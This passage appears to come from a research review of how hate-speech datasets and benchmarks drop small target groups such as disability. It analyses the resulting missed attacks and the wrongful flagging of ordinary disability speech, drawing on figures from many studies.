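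*WILDS* measures accuracy separately on toxic and harmless comments, and every group it kept has at least 500 of each. Because the team had also tripled the size of the test set, a group with over 500 comments in the original probably had more than 1,500 in the new one, but it could still have had too few toxic comments. If a fifth of 1,500 comments about mental illness were toxic, there would be only 300 to measure recall on. The smallest group that the team kept, other religions, has 520. At a recall of 70%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points with 300 comments and about four with 520, a small gain in precision for the loss of the only disability category.

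The team kept other small groups by merging them. The LGBTQ group combines five of Jigsaw's labels, and "other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religion. The team could have combined the four disability labels in the same way, and the paper does not explain why they didn't. Merging loses detail, since a result for "other religions" cannot show whether a model fails Jewish people in particular. But merging the disability labels would have kept some measure of how models treat disability.

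The team also argues that including the mental illness group would probably not change the ranking. The benchmark ranks models by their worst result on any group, and early models seemed to do better on comments about mental illness than on comments about the other groups. Adding a better result does leave the worst one unchanged, but the argument relies on the same estimates that the team considered too imprecise to use. It also assumes that later models will behave like the early ones.

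The paper's own experiments give a reason to doubt that assumption. When the team trained models with particular attention to comments mentioning Black people, results on those comments improved slightly, but results worsened on comments about some other groups, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people. The benchmark can reveal such a decline for LGBTQ people because it scores results for them, but it would miss one for people with a mental illness, whom it does not score.

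HateXplain's fairness score also leaves groups out. Mathew and colleagues counted a community as a target only if it appeared in at least 100 posts. Several groups on the paper's list, such as Hindus and indigenous people, did not meet this threshold. The score applies Jigsaw's formula to the ten communities that met it: African, Islam, Jewish, Gay, Women, Refugee, Arab, Caucasian, Hispanic and Asian.

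Leaving disability out of the score is odd given the language in the posts. Mathew and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the words that justified their verdicts, and "retarded" was one of the three most common content words highlighted in offensive posts. Those three words appeared in 47% of offensive posts. How a model handles "retarded" therefore affects a good part of the benchmark, but the score does not measure how the model treats disabled people.

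### How small is too small

The minimum sizes differ so much that a group large enough for one dataset could be too small for another. The lowest is in *SoftHateBench* (2026), which has at least 20 samples for each of its 28 target groups and tests whether moderation models catch hostility phrased as reasonable argument.

| Work | Smallest group it keeps | What the group has to be in |
|---|---|---|
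| *SoftHateBench* | 20 samples | The benchmark |
| Mathew and colleagues | 100 posts | The whole dataset |
| Jigsaw's competition | More than 500 comments | The test set |
| *WILDS* | At least 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments | The test set |
| *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* | 1% of hateful tweets | The combined dataset |

HateXplain's threshold of 100 posts allows bias to be measured on very few posts. Mathew and colleagues put a tenth of the posts in the test set and calculate bias only there, so a community with 100 posts would have about ten to score. *WILDS*, by contrast, dropped a group that probably had more than 1,500. Mathew and colleagues do not explain why they chose 100.

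With a percentage cutoff, the minimum class size depends on the size of the dataset. A cutoff of one percent requires 50 examples in a set of 5,000 hateful tweets and 5,000 examples in a set of 500,000. This can keep classes from becoming too unequal, but it does not ensure that a class has enough examples, and in a very large dataset it could remove a class with thousands.

### What the reasons justify

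Dataset and benchmark builders who leave out a small category usually cite class imbalance, unstable scores, comparability or cost. Each is a real problem, but it often justifies a smaller step than leaving the category out.

Class imbalance matters most for a classifier that has to choose one class per post. Walsh and Greaney cite two earlier studies whose models failed to identify the smallest class, and with 50 disability tweets theirs might well have failed too. This could justify not having a separate disability class, but it does not justify deleting the tweets from a classifier that only separates hateful from harmless posts. Walsh and Greaney trained such a classifier for comparison, using the same combined dataset, which had no disability class.

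Developers can also reduce the effects of imbalance without deleting anything. In *WILDS*, a standard model correctly classified 92.2% of comments overall, but only 57.4% of toxic comments that mentioned other religions, the smallest group. Training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments raised the worst group's accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%, averaged over five runs, and lowered overall accuracy to 89.8%. Because this method balanced toxic and harmless comments rather than groups, it may do less for a group with only a few dozen examples.

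Unstable scores are a good reason to keep a small group out of a ranking, where a lucky result on a few posts could decide the winner, but not to remove the group's posts from training. A team can also still publish the group's result separately. *WILDS* reports an accuracy of 76.0% for harmless comments about LGBTQ people, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points across training runs. The team could have reported a figure for mental illness in the same way, with a wider margin and a note that it did not count towards the ranking.

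One argument for keeping HateXplain's ten groups is that researchers can compare a new model with an old one only if they run the same test on both. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (2022) reports results for those groups, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses the dataset to measure bias. But researchers can preserve the comparison by reporting the standard score and adding a separate result for disability. Without that addition, a choice that Mathew and colleagues made in 2020 still determines whose treatment researchers measure.

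Inconsistent labeling across sources is harder to fix. If an insult is labeled as hate in one dataset and as merely offensive in another, combining them gives a classifier contradictory examples. Walsh and Greaney acknowledge this problem in the four classes they kept, so it alone cannot explain why they left out a fifth.

Cost is a strong reason not to collect and label new posts, especially for a small academic team, but a much weaker one when the labels already exist. Walsh and Greaney already had the Berkeley labels. If they had published a count of the disability tweets, later builders would have known whether the category had five examples or five hundred.

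## Attacks missed when the targeted group was absent from training

Walsh and Greaney trained a classifier to separate hateful tweets from harmless ones, using data that had no disability class. On a real platform, that classifier would still have to score posts attacking disabled people. They would be an unseen target, meaning a group that is attacked in posts during testing or use but not in the training data. Whether the classifier catches these attacks depends on how closely they resemble the attacks on other groups in its training data.

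### What carries over between groups

Some hostile language can be aimed at any group, so a classifier that has learned "should be shot" from attacks on immigrants has a fair chance of catching the same threat against blind people. But much hate speech is more specific to its target. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) looked for the words that most distinguish hate against one group from hate against others. Many were slurs or names for the group, while others were ordinary words tied to a stereotype, a history or a current dispute, such as "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. Learning these words does little to help a classifier detect attacks on wheelchair users.

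Ableist posts can also differ from racist ones in theme. Racist posts often try to push a group out, as in "send them home". Burnap and Williams (2016), in *Us and them*, call this "othering" and designed a classifier partly to detect its grammar. In hateful tweets about disabled athletes, they found less explicit othering and more mockery, including the wish to see disabled women fall. Ableism can also take the form of pity. "I'd rather die than live like that" contains no slur or threat, and a classifier trained on calls for expulsion is unlikely to give it a high score.

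Many words used in attacks on disabled people, such as "blind", "slow" and "vegetable", are harmless in most posts. If a dataset leaves out the ableist uses, a classifier trained on it may learn to treat these words as a sign that a post is safe.

A model that learns to recognise a threat against one group may miss it against another, even when the threat could apply to anyone. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, to mark the threatening words in posts. They used PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 posts in which annotators had marked the target, the threat and other parts. The model's F1 was 0.74 on PLEAD posts held back for testing. It fell to 0.57 on synthetic posts that combined the same threats with different targets and contexts, mostly because the model missed threats.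 For example, it marked "should be shot" in an attack on lesbians but not in a sentence about people who believe Indigenous Australians should be shot. The synthetic posts are sometimes clumsy, which could explain part of the drop. But a model trained on synthetic posts scored 0.73 on the real ones, so the difference in style cannot fully explain it.

### Deleting attacks or labelling them harmless

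A dataset builder who drops the disability category might delete the attacks on disabled people or leave them in the data as "non-hate". Talat and Hovy's scheme would leave them in as non-hate, because its only labels are "racism", "sexism" and "neither".

The loss function used in training shows why this is worse than deletion. Let z be the model's raw score for a post, which it converts to a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For the standard loss, the slope with respect to z is

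p − y

where y is 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless. Training moves z in the opposite direction to the slope. Suppose a model has learned enough from attacks on other groups to give an attack on disabled people a probability of 0.8:

| What the builder does with the post | p − y | Direct effect on the post's score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it as hateful | −0.2 | Small push up |
| Deletes it | No term in the loss | None |
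| Keeps it as harmless | 0.8 | Large push down |

The wrong label pushes the score down four times as hard as the right label would push it up, and this effect is strongest for attacks that the classifier would otherwise have caught. Deleting the examples at least preserves whatever the classifier has learned from attacks on other groups.

If the builder removes only the hateful posts about disability, words such as "wheelchair" appear in the training data only in posts labelled harmless. This can bias the classifier towards treating any post with those words as harmless. Removing the harmless posts too avoids this, but leaves the classifier with no examples of ordinary talk about disability, so it may wrongly flag such talk.

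### The Paralympics tweets

Burnap and Williams collected tweets containing "paralympic" for two weeks after the opening ceremony of the London Paralympics in August 2012. They drew a random sample of 2,000 and had at least four people judge whether each tweet was offensive or antagonistic about disability. They removed tweets on which the annotators were undecided or agreed less than 75%. Fifty-one of the remaining 1,914 tweets (2.7%) were hateful.

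They built two more datasets the same way. The one on race had 70 hateful tweets about Barack Obama's re-election, and the one on sexual orientation had 183 about Jason Collins, a basketball player who had come out as gay.

Their classifier was a support vector machine, an older method that in its simplest form gives each feature of a post a weight and adds up the weights. The features were short word sequences, terms from lists of slurs, and pairs of grammatically related words. For disability, a classifier that used only the slur list flagged no tweets.

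With training and testing on different parts of the Paralympics data, the classifier caught 31 of the 51 hateful tweets, a recall of 0.61. It wrongly flagged one harmless tweet, so its precision was 0.97. Burnap and Williams then trained on one dataset and tested on another:

| Training data | Attacks caught: disability (of 51) | Attacks caught: race (of 70) | Attacks caught: sexual orientation (of 183) |
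|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 0 | 45 | 18 |
| Sexual orientation | 0 | 20 | 67 |

Neither the race classifier nor the sexual orientation classifier caught any attacks on disabled people, and the disability classifier caught nothing in the other two datasets. The only transfer was between race and sexual orientation. Burnap and Williams suggest that this was because Collins is Black and gay, so some of the tweets about him were probably racist.

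The paper also tested one classifier that was trained on all three datasets to identify both hate and its category. This added 253 attacks on other groups to the training data, but the classifier still caught only 31 of the 51 attacks on disabled people and labelled the other 20 harmless. Its precision on attacks on disabled people fell to 0.91. A simpler pooled classifier, closer to what many platforms use, only separated hateful from harmless tweets. Its overall recall was 0.59, but the paper gives no recall figure for attacks on disabled people.

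The zeros are less conclusive than they look, because the tweets in each category came from a single event. Switching from race to disability also meant switching from an American election to a sporting event in London. Some of the most heavily weighted features for race paired "won" with "Obama" or "black", so the race classifier might also have failed on racist tweets about football. Words that never appear in training have no weight in this kind of classifier, so a tweet made up mostly of new words gets the default label. Here the default was "harmless", because about 90% or more of the tweets in each dataset were harmless.

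A test on hateful tweets about disability from a second event would have helped separate the two explanations. If the classifier trained on Paralympics tweets had missed those as well, the change of event would account for much of the failure.

### Separating the group from the dataset

In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (2025), Parent, Georgiades and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on tweets about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women. These tweets all had the same sentence pattern, with the group's name followed by a negative verb. The researchers then tested the classifiers on more varied tweets and scored attacks on those four groups separately from attacks on other groups.

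| Classifier | F1, original dataset | F1, new dataset, familiar groups | F1, new dataset, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

These scores average the F1 for identity hate and the F1 for everything else, so random guessing would score about 0.50. Parent and colleagues conclude that unseen groups add to the difficulty but are not its main source. This conclusion fits the support vector machine, which lost 16 points when the dataset changed and another 6 when the group changed as well. It fits naive Bayes less well, because the new groups account for about half of its loss. The random forest was already close to random guessing on familiar groups, so its score had little room to fall.

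A poor result on a new dataset is therefore weak evidence about unseen groups in particular. *HateBench* (2025) similarly reports that a more recent detector performed much worse on datasets it was not trained on, and that detectors trained on several datasets generally held up better.

For each group, Yoder and colleagues gathered equal numbers of hateful posts from the same four datasets, including HateXplain and the Berkeley corpus, and added harmless posts until these made up 70% of the total. They then trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on posts about one group and tested it on posts about another. F1 was often above 0.70 when the groups matched and below 0.40 when they did not. Flagging every post would have scored 0.46. The number of attacks the model missed cannot be calculated from F1 alone, because an F1 of 0.40 could mean a precision of 0.70 and a recall of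 0.28, or a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.60.

Models performed better when the group they were tested on belonged to the same broad category as the group they were trained on. Yoder and colleagues pooled the groups into race or ethnicity, religion, and gender or sexuality, and F1 sometimes fell by almost half when a model trained on one category was tested on another. The loss was smaller between race and religion, perhaps because people who post hate often conflate the two, as with Muslims and Arabs. Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalised made less difference. The effect of category is discouraging for detecting hate against disabled people, because disability has no obvious similarity to any of the three categories.

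The study could not test disability, the group most likely to be unseen in practice. A group needed at least 900 hateful posts, a quarter of them from each of the four datasets. Each post could be used twice, so a group needed about 113 different posts from every dataset. HateXplain alone would probably have ruled disability out, however many examples the other three contained. *Tad* (Xi and Singh, 2024) also left disability out of its tests of unseen targets, because HateXplain had fewer than 60 posts labelled as hate against that group.

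### Why the number of examples explains only part of the gap

A group can also do badly when it has some examples. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on a dataset covering many groups. Its accuracy was 43% for gay men and about 85% for South Asian people. Here are eight of the 15 groups they compared, where "shared vocabulary" is the proportion of a group's most frequent words that are also frequent in the rest of the data:

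| Group | Training posts | Shared vocabulary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 0.65 | 73% |
| Immigrants | 545 | 0.58 | 66% |
| Disabled people | 374 | 0.58 | 83% |
| South Asian people | 274 | 0.51 | 86% |
| Gay men | 217 | 0.43 | 43% |
| Black women | 144 | 0.45 | 41% |
| East Asian people | 144 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Hispanic people | 57 | 0.15 | 60% |

Accuracy for Black people rose as Shah and colleagues added training posts about them in stages, but the amount of data explains the differences between groups poorly. Black women and East Asian people had the same number of training posts, yet accuracy for the two groups differed by 33 points. Women had six times as many posts as South Asian people and a lower accuracy. Across all 15 groups, the rank correlation between training posts and accuracy is only about 0.36.

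Shah and colleagues suggest differences in style as a second cause, but the rank correlation between shared vocabulary and accuracy is only slightly stronger, at about 0.41. The two lowest results are for people attacked on two grounds at once, which neither measure captures. Chance may also play a part, because the researchers included any group with at least 25 test posts, and with 25 posts an accuracy of 43% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

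The 83% for disabled people suggests that a few hundred examples can help a lot when the rest of the dataset is large. But this is one result from one dataset, and people trying to fool a classifier wrote many of its posts, so the result could differ for a platform's posts.

Shah and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model predicts whether each word has a hateful sense in context before it judges the whole post. This narrowed the overall gap, raising accuracy to 57% for gay men and 59% for Black women, but accuracy for disabled people fell from 83% to 80%.

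### Holding out age and disability

In *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on posts from the Berkeley corpus about race, origin, gender, religion and sexuality, then tested them on posts about age or disability. They deliberately removed every post that mentioned age or disability from the training data, whether hateful or not, which left about 31,400 posts. The test set had 277 hateful and 282 harmless posts, some of which also mentioned a group covered in training.

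GetFair is designed to make the classifier classify a post by how it talks about people instead of whom it talks about. BERT first turns the post into a list of numbers, and a filter is meant to remove information about the group from them. A second network is trained to predict the group from the filtered numbers. The filter is trained to make those predictions fail while keeping the hate speech classification correct.

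GetFair uses another network to generate each group's filter from a numerical representation of the group's name, and training encourages groups with related names to have related filters. The method can therefore produce a filter for "disability" without training on any posts about disability. The group a post mentions must still be identified. Chen's team took this from the annotators' labels, but a platform would have to detect it.

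Chen and colleagues compared GetFair with five other methods for reducing bias, all using BERT. They did not test BERT without any of these methods, so there is no "before" figure from which to calculate the improvement. Nor does the paper report recall for this test, but it can be worked out from the accuracy A and F1. The number of errors is E = 559(1 − A), and the number of attacks caught is

F1 × E / [2(1 − F1)]

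which gives these approximate results:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | 70.7% | 0.73 | 80% | 39% |
| FairReprogram | 70.6% | 0.71 | 74% | 32% |
| FEAG | 66.9% | 0.62 | 54% | 20% |
| Shah and colleagues' method | 64.2% | 0.56 | 45% | 17% |
| SAM | 63.5% | 0.46 | 32% | 5% |
| LWBC | 59.6% | 0.64 | 73% | 54% |

GetFair caught the most attacks, about 222 of 277, but it also flagged about 109 of the 282 harmless posts. It was more accurate than FairReprogram by the equivalent of less than one post. FairReprogram was very slightly better at ranking hateful posts above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold for flagging (0.778 against 0.773). GetFair's higher recall therefore seems to come more from flagging more posts than from telling hateful and harmless ones apart more reliably.

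The paper's fairness scores look much better, but they measure only how evenly the misses are spread across groups, not how many there are. GetFair's miss rate for each group differed from its overall miss rate by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

These results also combine age and disability, so if most of the test posts were about age, recall for disability alone could be far above or below 80%. Because Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test with age and disability included in training, the results cannot show how much the exclusion reduced recall.

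### How far pretraining narrows the gap

The 2016 support vector machine had no information about words absent from its training data, but a pretrained language model has already processed a great deal of text. It may represent "wheelchair user" and "immigrant" as similar in some ways, because both refer to people, and so apply what it has learned about attacks on one group to attacks on the other.

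Using a stronger language model raises scores on unseen targets. In experiments by Yoder and colleagues, DistilBERT beat a simple word-based classifier by at least 0.1 in F1, although both had trouble with the same kinds of transfer. Chen and colleagues got a larger gain by replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a similar but somewhat larger model, in their GetFair method. This raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.79 when religion and sexuality were held out of training. They did not report the same comparison for age and disability.

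A gap remains even so. Xi and Singh tested BERT and HateBERT, a version with extra pretraining on posts from banned Reddit communities, on HateXplain's three labels (hate, offensive and normal):

| Group in the test | BERT, group in training | BERT, group unseen | HateBERT, group in training | HateBERT, group unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Religion | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
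| Sexual orientation | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The extra pretraining on abusive posts added only one to three points for unseen groups. The true gap may be wider than the table shows, because Xi and Singh used a fifth of the "unseen" group's posts to tune the models. Their own method, which adds a list of offensive words and adjusts the model to the new group, raised BERT's F1 on unseen groups by two to six points.

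Larger models also do worse on groups absent from their training data. Calabrese and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on PLEAD and tested them on TARGET, a benchmark they built with new groups, including veterans, several nationalities and people with serious diseases (the closest it comes to disability). Both models scored above 0.75 on PLEAD and about 0.47 or lower on TARGET. Replacing most of the training posts with synthetic ones that paired every group with every kind of hostility raised the best TARGET score to 0.52.

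Some of that loss has other causes. TARGET's score combines eight tests, some of which don't involve a new group. The models also had to name the kind of hate, which is harder than separating hateful posts from harmless ones. An expert who checked a sample of the posts judged only 76% of the labels correct, so even a perfect model could not score close to 1.

Recent systems often detect explicit attacks on disabled people as reliably as explicit attacks on other groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four prompted language models test sentences that differed only in the targeted group. The models did not miss measurably more attacks on disabled people, though two missed clearly more attacks on women. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, caught 81.2% of hateful posts about disability, against 80.6% for all groups. Detection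 still varies between groups. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the average detection scores of eight open models ranged from 0.57 for attacks on women to 0.69 for attacks on LGBTQ+ people.

None of these three tests controlled what the models had seen in training, so a good result for disability may only mean that their training included ableist posts. Explicit sentences are also easier to classify. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found that four language models could identify language related to autism but often missed its harmful meaning, because they tended to rely on keywords while human annotators considered the context and the speaker.

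### The missing comparison for disability

*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* cites a 2021 study by Manerba and Tonelli as evidence that classifiers recognise ableist language poorly. This does not show that missing training data is the cause, because ableist remarks may be harder to recognise even for a classifier trained on many of them.

To isolate the cause, researchers would need to train the same modern classifier with and without attacks on disabled people and compare the two versions' recall on real ableist posts. Burnap and Williams came closest, but they used an older classifier and studied a single event. Chen's team used a pretrained model but had no version trained on disability to compare it with. Neither team measured the effect of labelling the attacks harmless in the training data, which could well do more damage than deleting them.

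A builder with a few hundred labelled attacks on the group could run this comparison by setting some aside for testing and training the classifier four times: with the remaining attacks labelled correctly, with them deleted, with them labelled harmless, and with an equal number of attacks on other groups deleted instead. The last version would show how much of any drop in detection comes from having fewer hateful examples. The test posts should come from several sources and include some without slurs, so that the result does not depend on one event or a few familiar insults.

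## Ordinary speech about disability wrongly flagged as hateful

A classifier that misses attacks on disabled people can also flag harmless posts in which disabled people describe their lives. This usually happens because the training data contains too few harmless examples. If "disabled" appears mostly in insults, the classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate and give a high hate score to a post like "I've been disabled since birth and I love my new flat". Collecting more attacks to help the classifier catch missed hate can make this worse.

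### How a word comes to signal hate

Take an invented training set of 1,000 hateful and 9,000 harmless posts, in which "disabled" appears in 40 of the hateful posts and 10 of the harmless ones. A simple word-counting classifier compares how common the word is in each class:

(40 / 1,000) ÷ (10 / 9,000) = 36

When a post contains "disabled", the classifier multiplies its estimated odds that the post is hateful by 36. Suppose it would give the post about the flat a 5% chance of being hateful without that word, or odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying by 36 gives odds of 180 to 95, a chance of 65%.

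| Invented training data | Hateful posts with "disabled" | Harmless posts with "disabled" | Odds multiplied by | Score for the post about the flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 40 | 10 | 36 | 65% |
| With 40 more attacks | 80 | 10 | 69 | 78% |
| With 150 more harmless posts | 40 | 160 | 2.3 | 11% |

A modern language model processes the word in context, so the effect is usually weaker, but training still reinforces any shortcut that gives the right answer on most training posts. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) measures how far a group's name alone is enough to make a classifier label a post hateful. The higher that figure, the more errors to expect on neutral or friendly sentences about the group.

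Keyword searches tend to produce this imbalance because dataset builders search for slurs. Yoder and colleagues note that classifiers often associate a group's names, especially derogatory ones, with hate. Some disabled people have reclaimed "cripple" and "gimp", and disabled creators interviewed for *Ignorance is Not Bliss* feared that AI filters would remove those words no matter who used them.

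A word can raise a post's toxicity score even when most posts containing it are harmless. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, examined the comments from Jigsaw's 2019 competition. Annotators had labelled 21% of the 4,889 comments mentioning mental illness as toxic, against 8% of all comments. A mention therefore roughly triples the odds of toxicity, even though most of these comments were harmless. The comments on mental illness also used words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" unusually often, even after the researchers balanced toxic and harmless comments. The researchers suggest that these associations may add to the bias. They left out the other disability labels, which had fewer than 100 comments each.

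### Sentences that differ only in a disability phrase

Researchers can isolate the effect of a phrase by changing only that phrase in a sentence. Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people. They scored the sentences before and after the replacement with Perspective, Jigsaw's tool for rating the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1.

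Phrases that disability and anti-discrimination guidelines recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the score by 0.007 on average. Phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. Part of the larger rise may be justified, since some of those phrases can be insults. The effect also varied by type of disability, and for some types even recommended phrases raised the score by more than their overall average.

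The shifts look far larger in the short sentences that the paper gives as examples:

| Person or people mentioned | Score in "I am…" | Score in "I will fight for…" |
|---|---|---|
| No disability mentioned | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Blind | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Deaf | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| With mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |

In a short sentence, the model has little besides the mention of disability to base its score on, while a Reddit sentence usually has other words that raise or lower the score. The examples are therefore weak evidence of how the model scores a typical comment, but people do introduce themselves in sentences like these.

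Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, compared different ways of naming a disability. In sentences from Reddit and Twitter, they replaced "disability" and "disabled" with terms from four groups, producing 4,201 sentences. They then scored these with two versions of Toxic-BERT, an open toxicity classifier. One version had learned from Wikipedia comments and the other from the data for Jigsaw's 2019 competition, which set out to reduce this very error. The average toxicity scores were:

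| Terms inserted | Examples | Wikipedia version | Jigsaw 2019 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | "hearing loss", "visual impairment" | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Everyday | "deaf", "blind", "autistic" | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| For people without disabilities | "neurotypical", "non-disabled" | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Common adjectives | "good", "new" | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The everyday terms had by far the highest scores, and the newer training data only halved those scores. But that group also includes "mentally handicapped" and "physically handicapped". The paper averages all five terms, so it doesn't show how much "deaf" or "blind" contributes.

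The team also inserted the terms into ten templates, including one about a neighbour with a butterfly garden, and compared the results with sentences that named no group. Everyday terms raised the toxicity score by an average of 0.06 in the Wikipedia version and 0.10 in the Jigsaw version, which was supposed to be less biased. Clinical terms raised it by 0.01 in both. An increase of 0.10 changes the decision only for a post that was already within 0.10 of the threshold, so these averages don't show how often posts would be wrongly removed.

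Four sentiment tools, which judge whether text is positive or negative, also gave lower scores to sentences with disability terms. In Fetzer (2023), *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say*, Narayanan Venkit describes all the models as significantly biased against disability. That description fits the two toxicity classifiers for everyday terms but hardly for clinical ones.

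### Tests of newer systems

Perspective and Toxic-BERT have both changed or been partly replaced by other systems since those studies, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. "Disabled" was among the words that contributed most to wrongful flags on ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written sentences about different groups.

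Google's service wrongly flagged up to 99% of the harmless ToxiGen sentences about Jewish and disabled people. The other services did not do this, and most services tended instead to miss attacks on disabled people. Google scored 41% for disability and OpenAI scored 93% on a measure of how well a service ranks hateful text above harmless text, where guessing gives 50%.

The choice of categories may explain part of Google's result. Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories they judged relevant for each service, and their list for Google includes "Health" and "Religion & belief". If they counted those scores, a harmless sentence about deafness could count as hate just because it concerns health.

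Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked at the reasons for wrongful flags. They ran online comments, film plots and television summaries through five services, and for services that return a yes-or-no flag they calculated

speech suppression = the group's false positive rate / the overall false positive rate

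A value above 1 means the service wrongly flags text about the group more often than text in general. The services were more likely to suppress text about seven of the nine groups studied, including disabled people, though disability was not the worst-affected group for any service. Text about disability was more likely to trigger flags for self-harm or health, while text about non-Christian religions was more likely to trigger flags for violence or hate.

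Adding harmless disability posts to a hate classifier's training data may fix only part of the problem. A post about living with depression could pass the hate classifier and still be removed because a separate self-harm classifier flags it.

Direct tests of 2026 systems are harder to find. *DisaBench* (2026) includes harmless prompts about disability and uses annotators with lived experience, but it evaluates harms from language models in general. For bias in toxicity classifiers, it still cites the 2020 study by Hutchinson and colleagues.

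### Why the comparison matters

A test by Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* seems to contradict the earlier ones. They filled each of 333 sentence templates, some hateful and some harmless, with the names of seven groups in turn, and five models scored the resulting 2,331 sentences. The researchers then subtracted each template's median score from the scores of its sentences to isolate the effect of the group's name.

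Naming gay people, Black people or Muslims raised the score in every model, while naming disabled people or women lowered it. The largest increase, 33.9 percentage points for Black people, came from ToxDect-roberta, a classifier whose developers had tried to reduce bias.

Both sets of results can be right, because the baselines differ. Hutchinson and colleagues compared a disability phrase with a pronoun, whereas Jin and colleagues compared disabled people with six other groups. "Disabled people" could score higher than "people" but lower than "Muslims". An auditor who compares disabled people only with other groups could conclude that they face no wrongful flagging, when they face less of it than the other groups do.

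Negative emotion in a post can trigger a false flag, as can the group's name. Jin and colleagues also used GPT-HateCheck, a set of machine-written test posts, and had GPT-4 label the emotion in each. HateBERT correctly passed 91% of harmless posts with positive emotions but only 32% of those with negative ones. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 passed 98% and 94%. These figures cover all seven groups, not just disability, but they suggest that an older classifier might pass "I love my new wheelchair" and flag an angry post about a broken lift. Training on only cheerful harmless posts would not fix this weakness.

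### Catching more attacks at the cost of more wrongful flags

Jin and colleagues adjusted models' scores on GPT-HateCheck by subtracting each model's average bias for a group. This raised the scores of posts about disabled people, which in effect lowered the threshold for flagging them. Perspective's recall for attacks on disabled people rose from 55% to 75%, while its precision fell from 98% to 96%.

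About two-thirds of the test posts were hateful, which makes the change look better than it would on a platform where hateful posts are rarer. If that share also holds for the disability posts, Perspective's false positive rate on them rose from roughly 2% to 6%. On a platform where 100 of every 10,000 posts about disability are hateful, the change would catch 20 more hateful posts and wrongly flag about 400 more harmless ones.

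Disabled people suffer much of the harm from both errors. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that disabled people are more likely than others to talk about disability, so biased removals limit their part in public discussion. Even a tool that only prompts people to reconsider a comment can offend them if it repeatedly flags how they describe themselves. Participants in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* worried that wrongful filtering would discourage conversation and hinder activism, and one expected it to affect posts about disability and sex in particular. These are fears about proposed filters rather than measured effects, though some participants based them on bad experiences with moderation.

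The trade-off between missing hate speech and wrongly flagging ordinary speech depends on the classifier. Adjusting the scores of the larger Llama Guard 3 didn't change the results for disabled people, because nearly all its scores were already close to 0 or 1. But even without adjustment, it had a recall of 93% and a precision of 99%, both higher than Perspective's after the correction.

### Whether dropping the category helps

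In the invented example, deleting all 50 posts that contain "disabled" removes the problem because the word no longer affects the odds. The post about the flat then gets 5%, based only on its other words.

However, a pretrained model may already associate disability with negative words. Hutchinson and colleagues had BERT complete sentences about people with and without disabilities, then rated the suggested words with a sentiment tool. For most of the disability phrases, a larger share of the suggestions were negative than for the sentences about people without disabilities. BERT had formed these associations before any training on hate speech, so deleting a category from the hate speech data would not necessarily remove them.

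The classifier ToxDect-roberta gives some indirect evidence about the effect of scarcity, because it was trained on the dataset by Founta and colleagues, which has few attacks on disabled people. On GPT-HateCheck, Jin and colleagues found that it caught 23% of attacks on disabled people and 97% of attacks on Muslims. If two-thirds of each group's test posts were hateful, its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless posts about disabled people and 37% of those about Muslims. Scarcity may have reduced wrongful flags on posts about disabled people, but only because the classifier flagged so few of those posts at all. The pattern is loose, since the classifier caught a similar share of attacks on women (25%) but, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless posts about them.

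Leaving a group out of the training data entirely does not guarantee a low false positive rate either. One method that Chen and colleagues trained without any posts about age or disability still flagged more than half of the harmless posts on those topics, though they had no version trained with such posts for comparison. Parent and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar groups, but reported precision, recall and F1 without a separate false positive rate.

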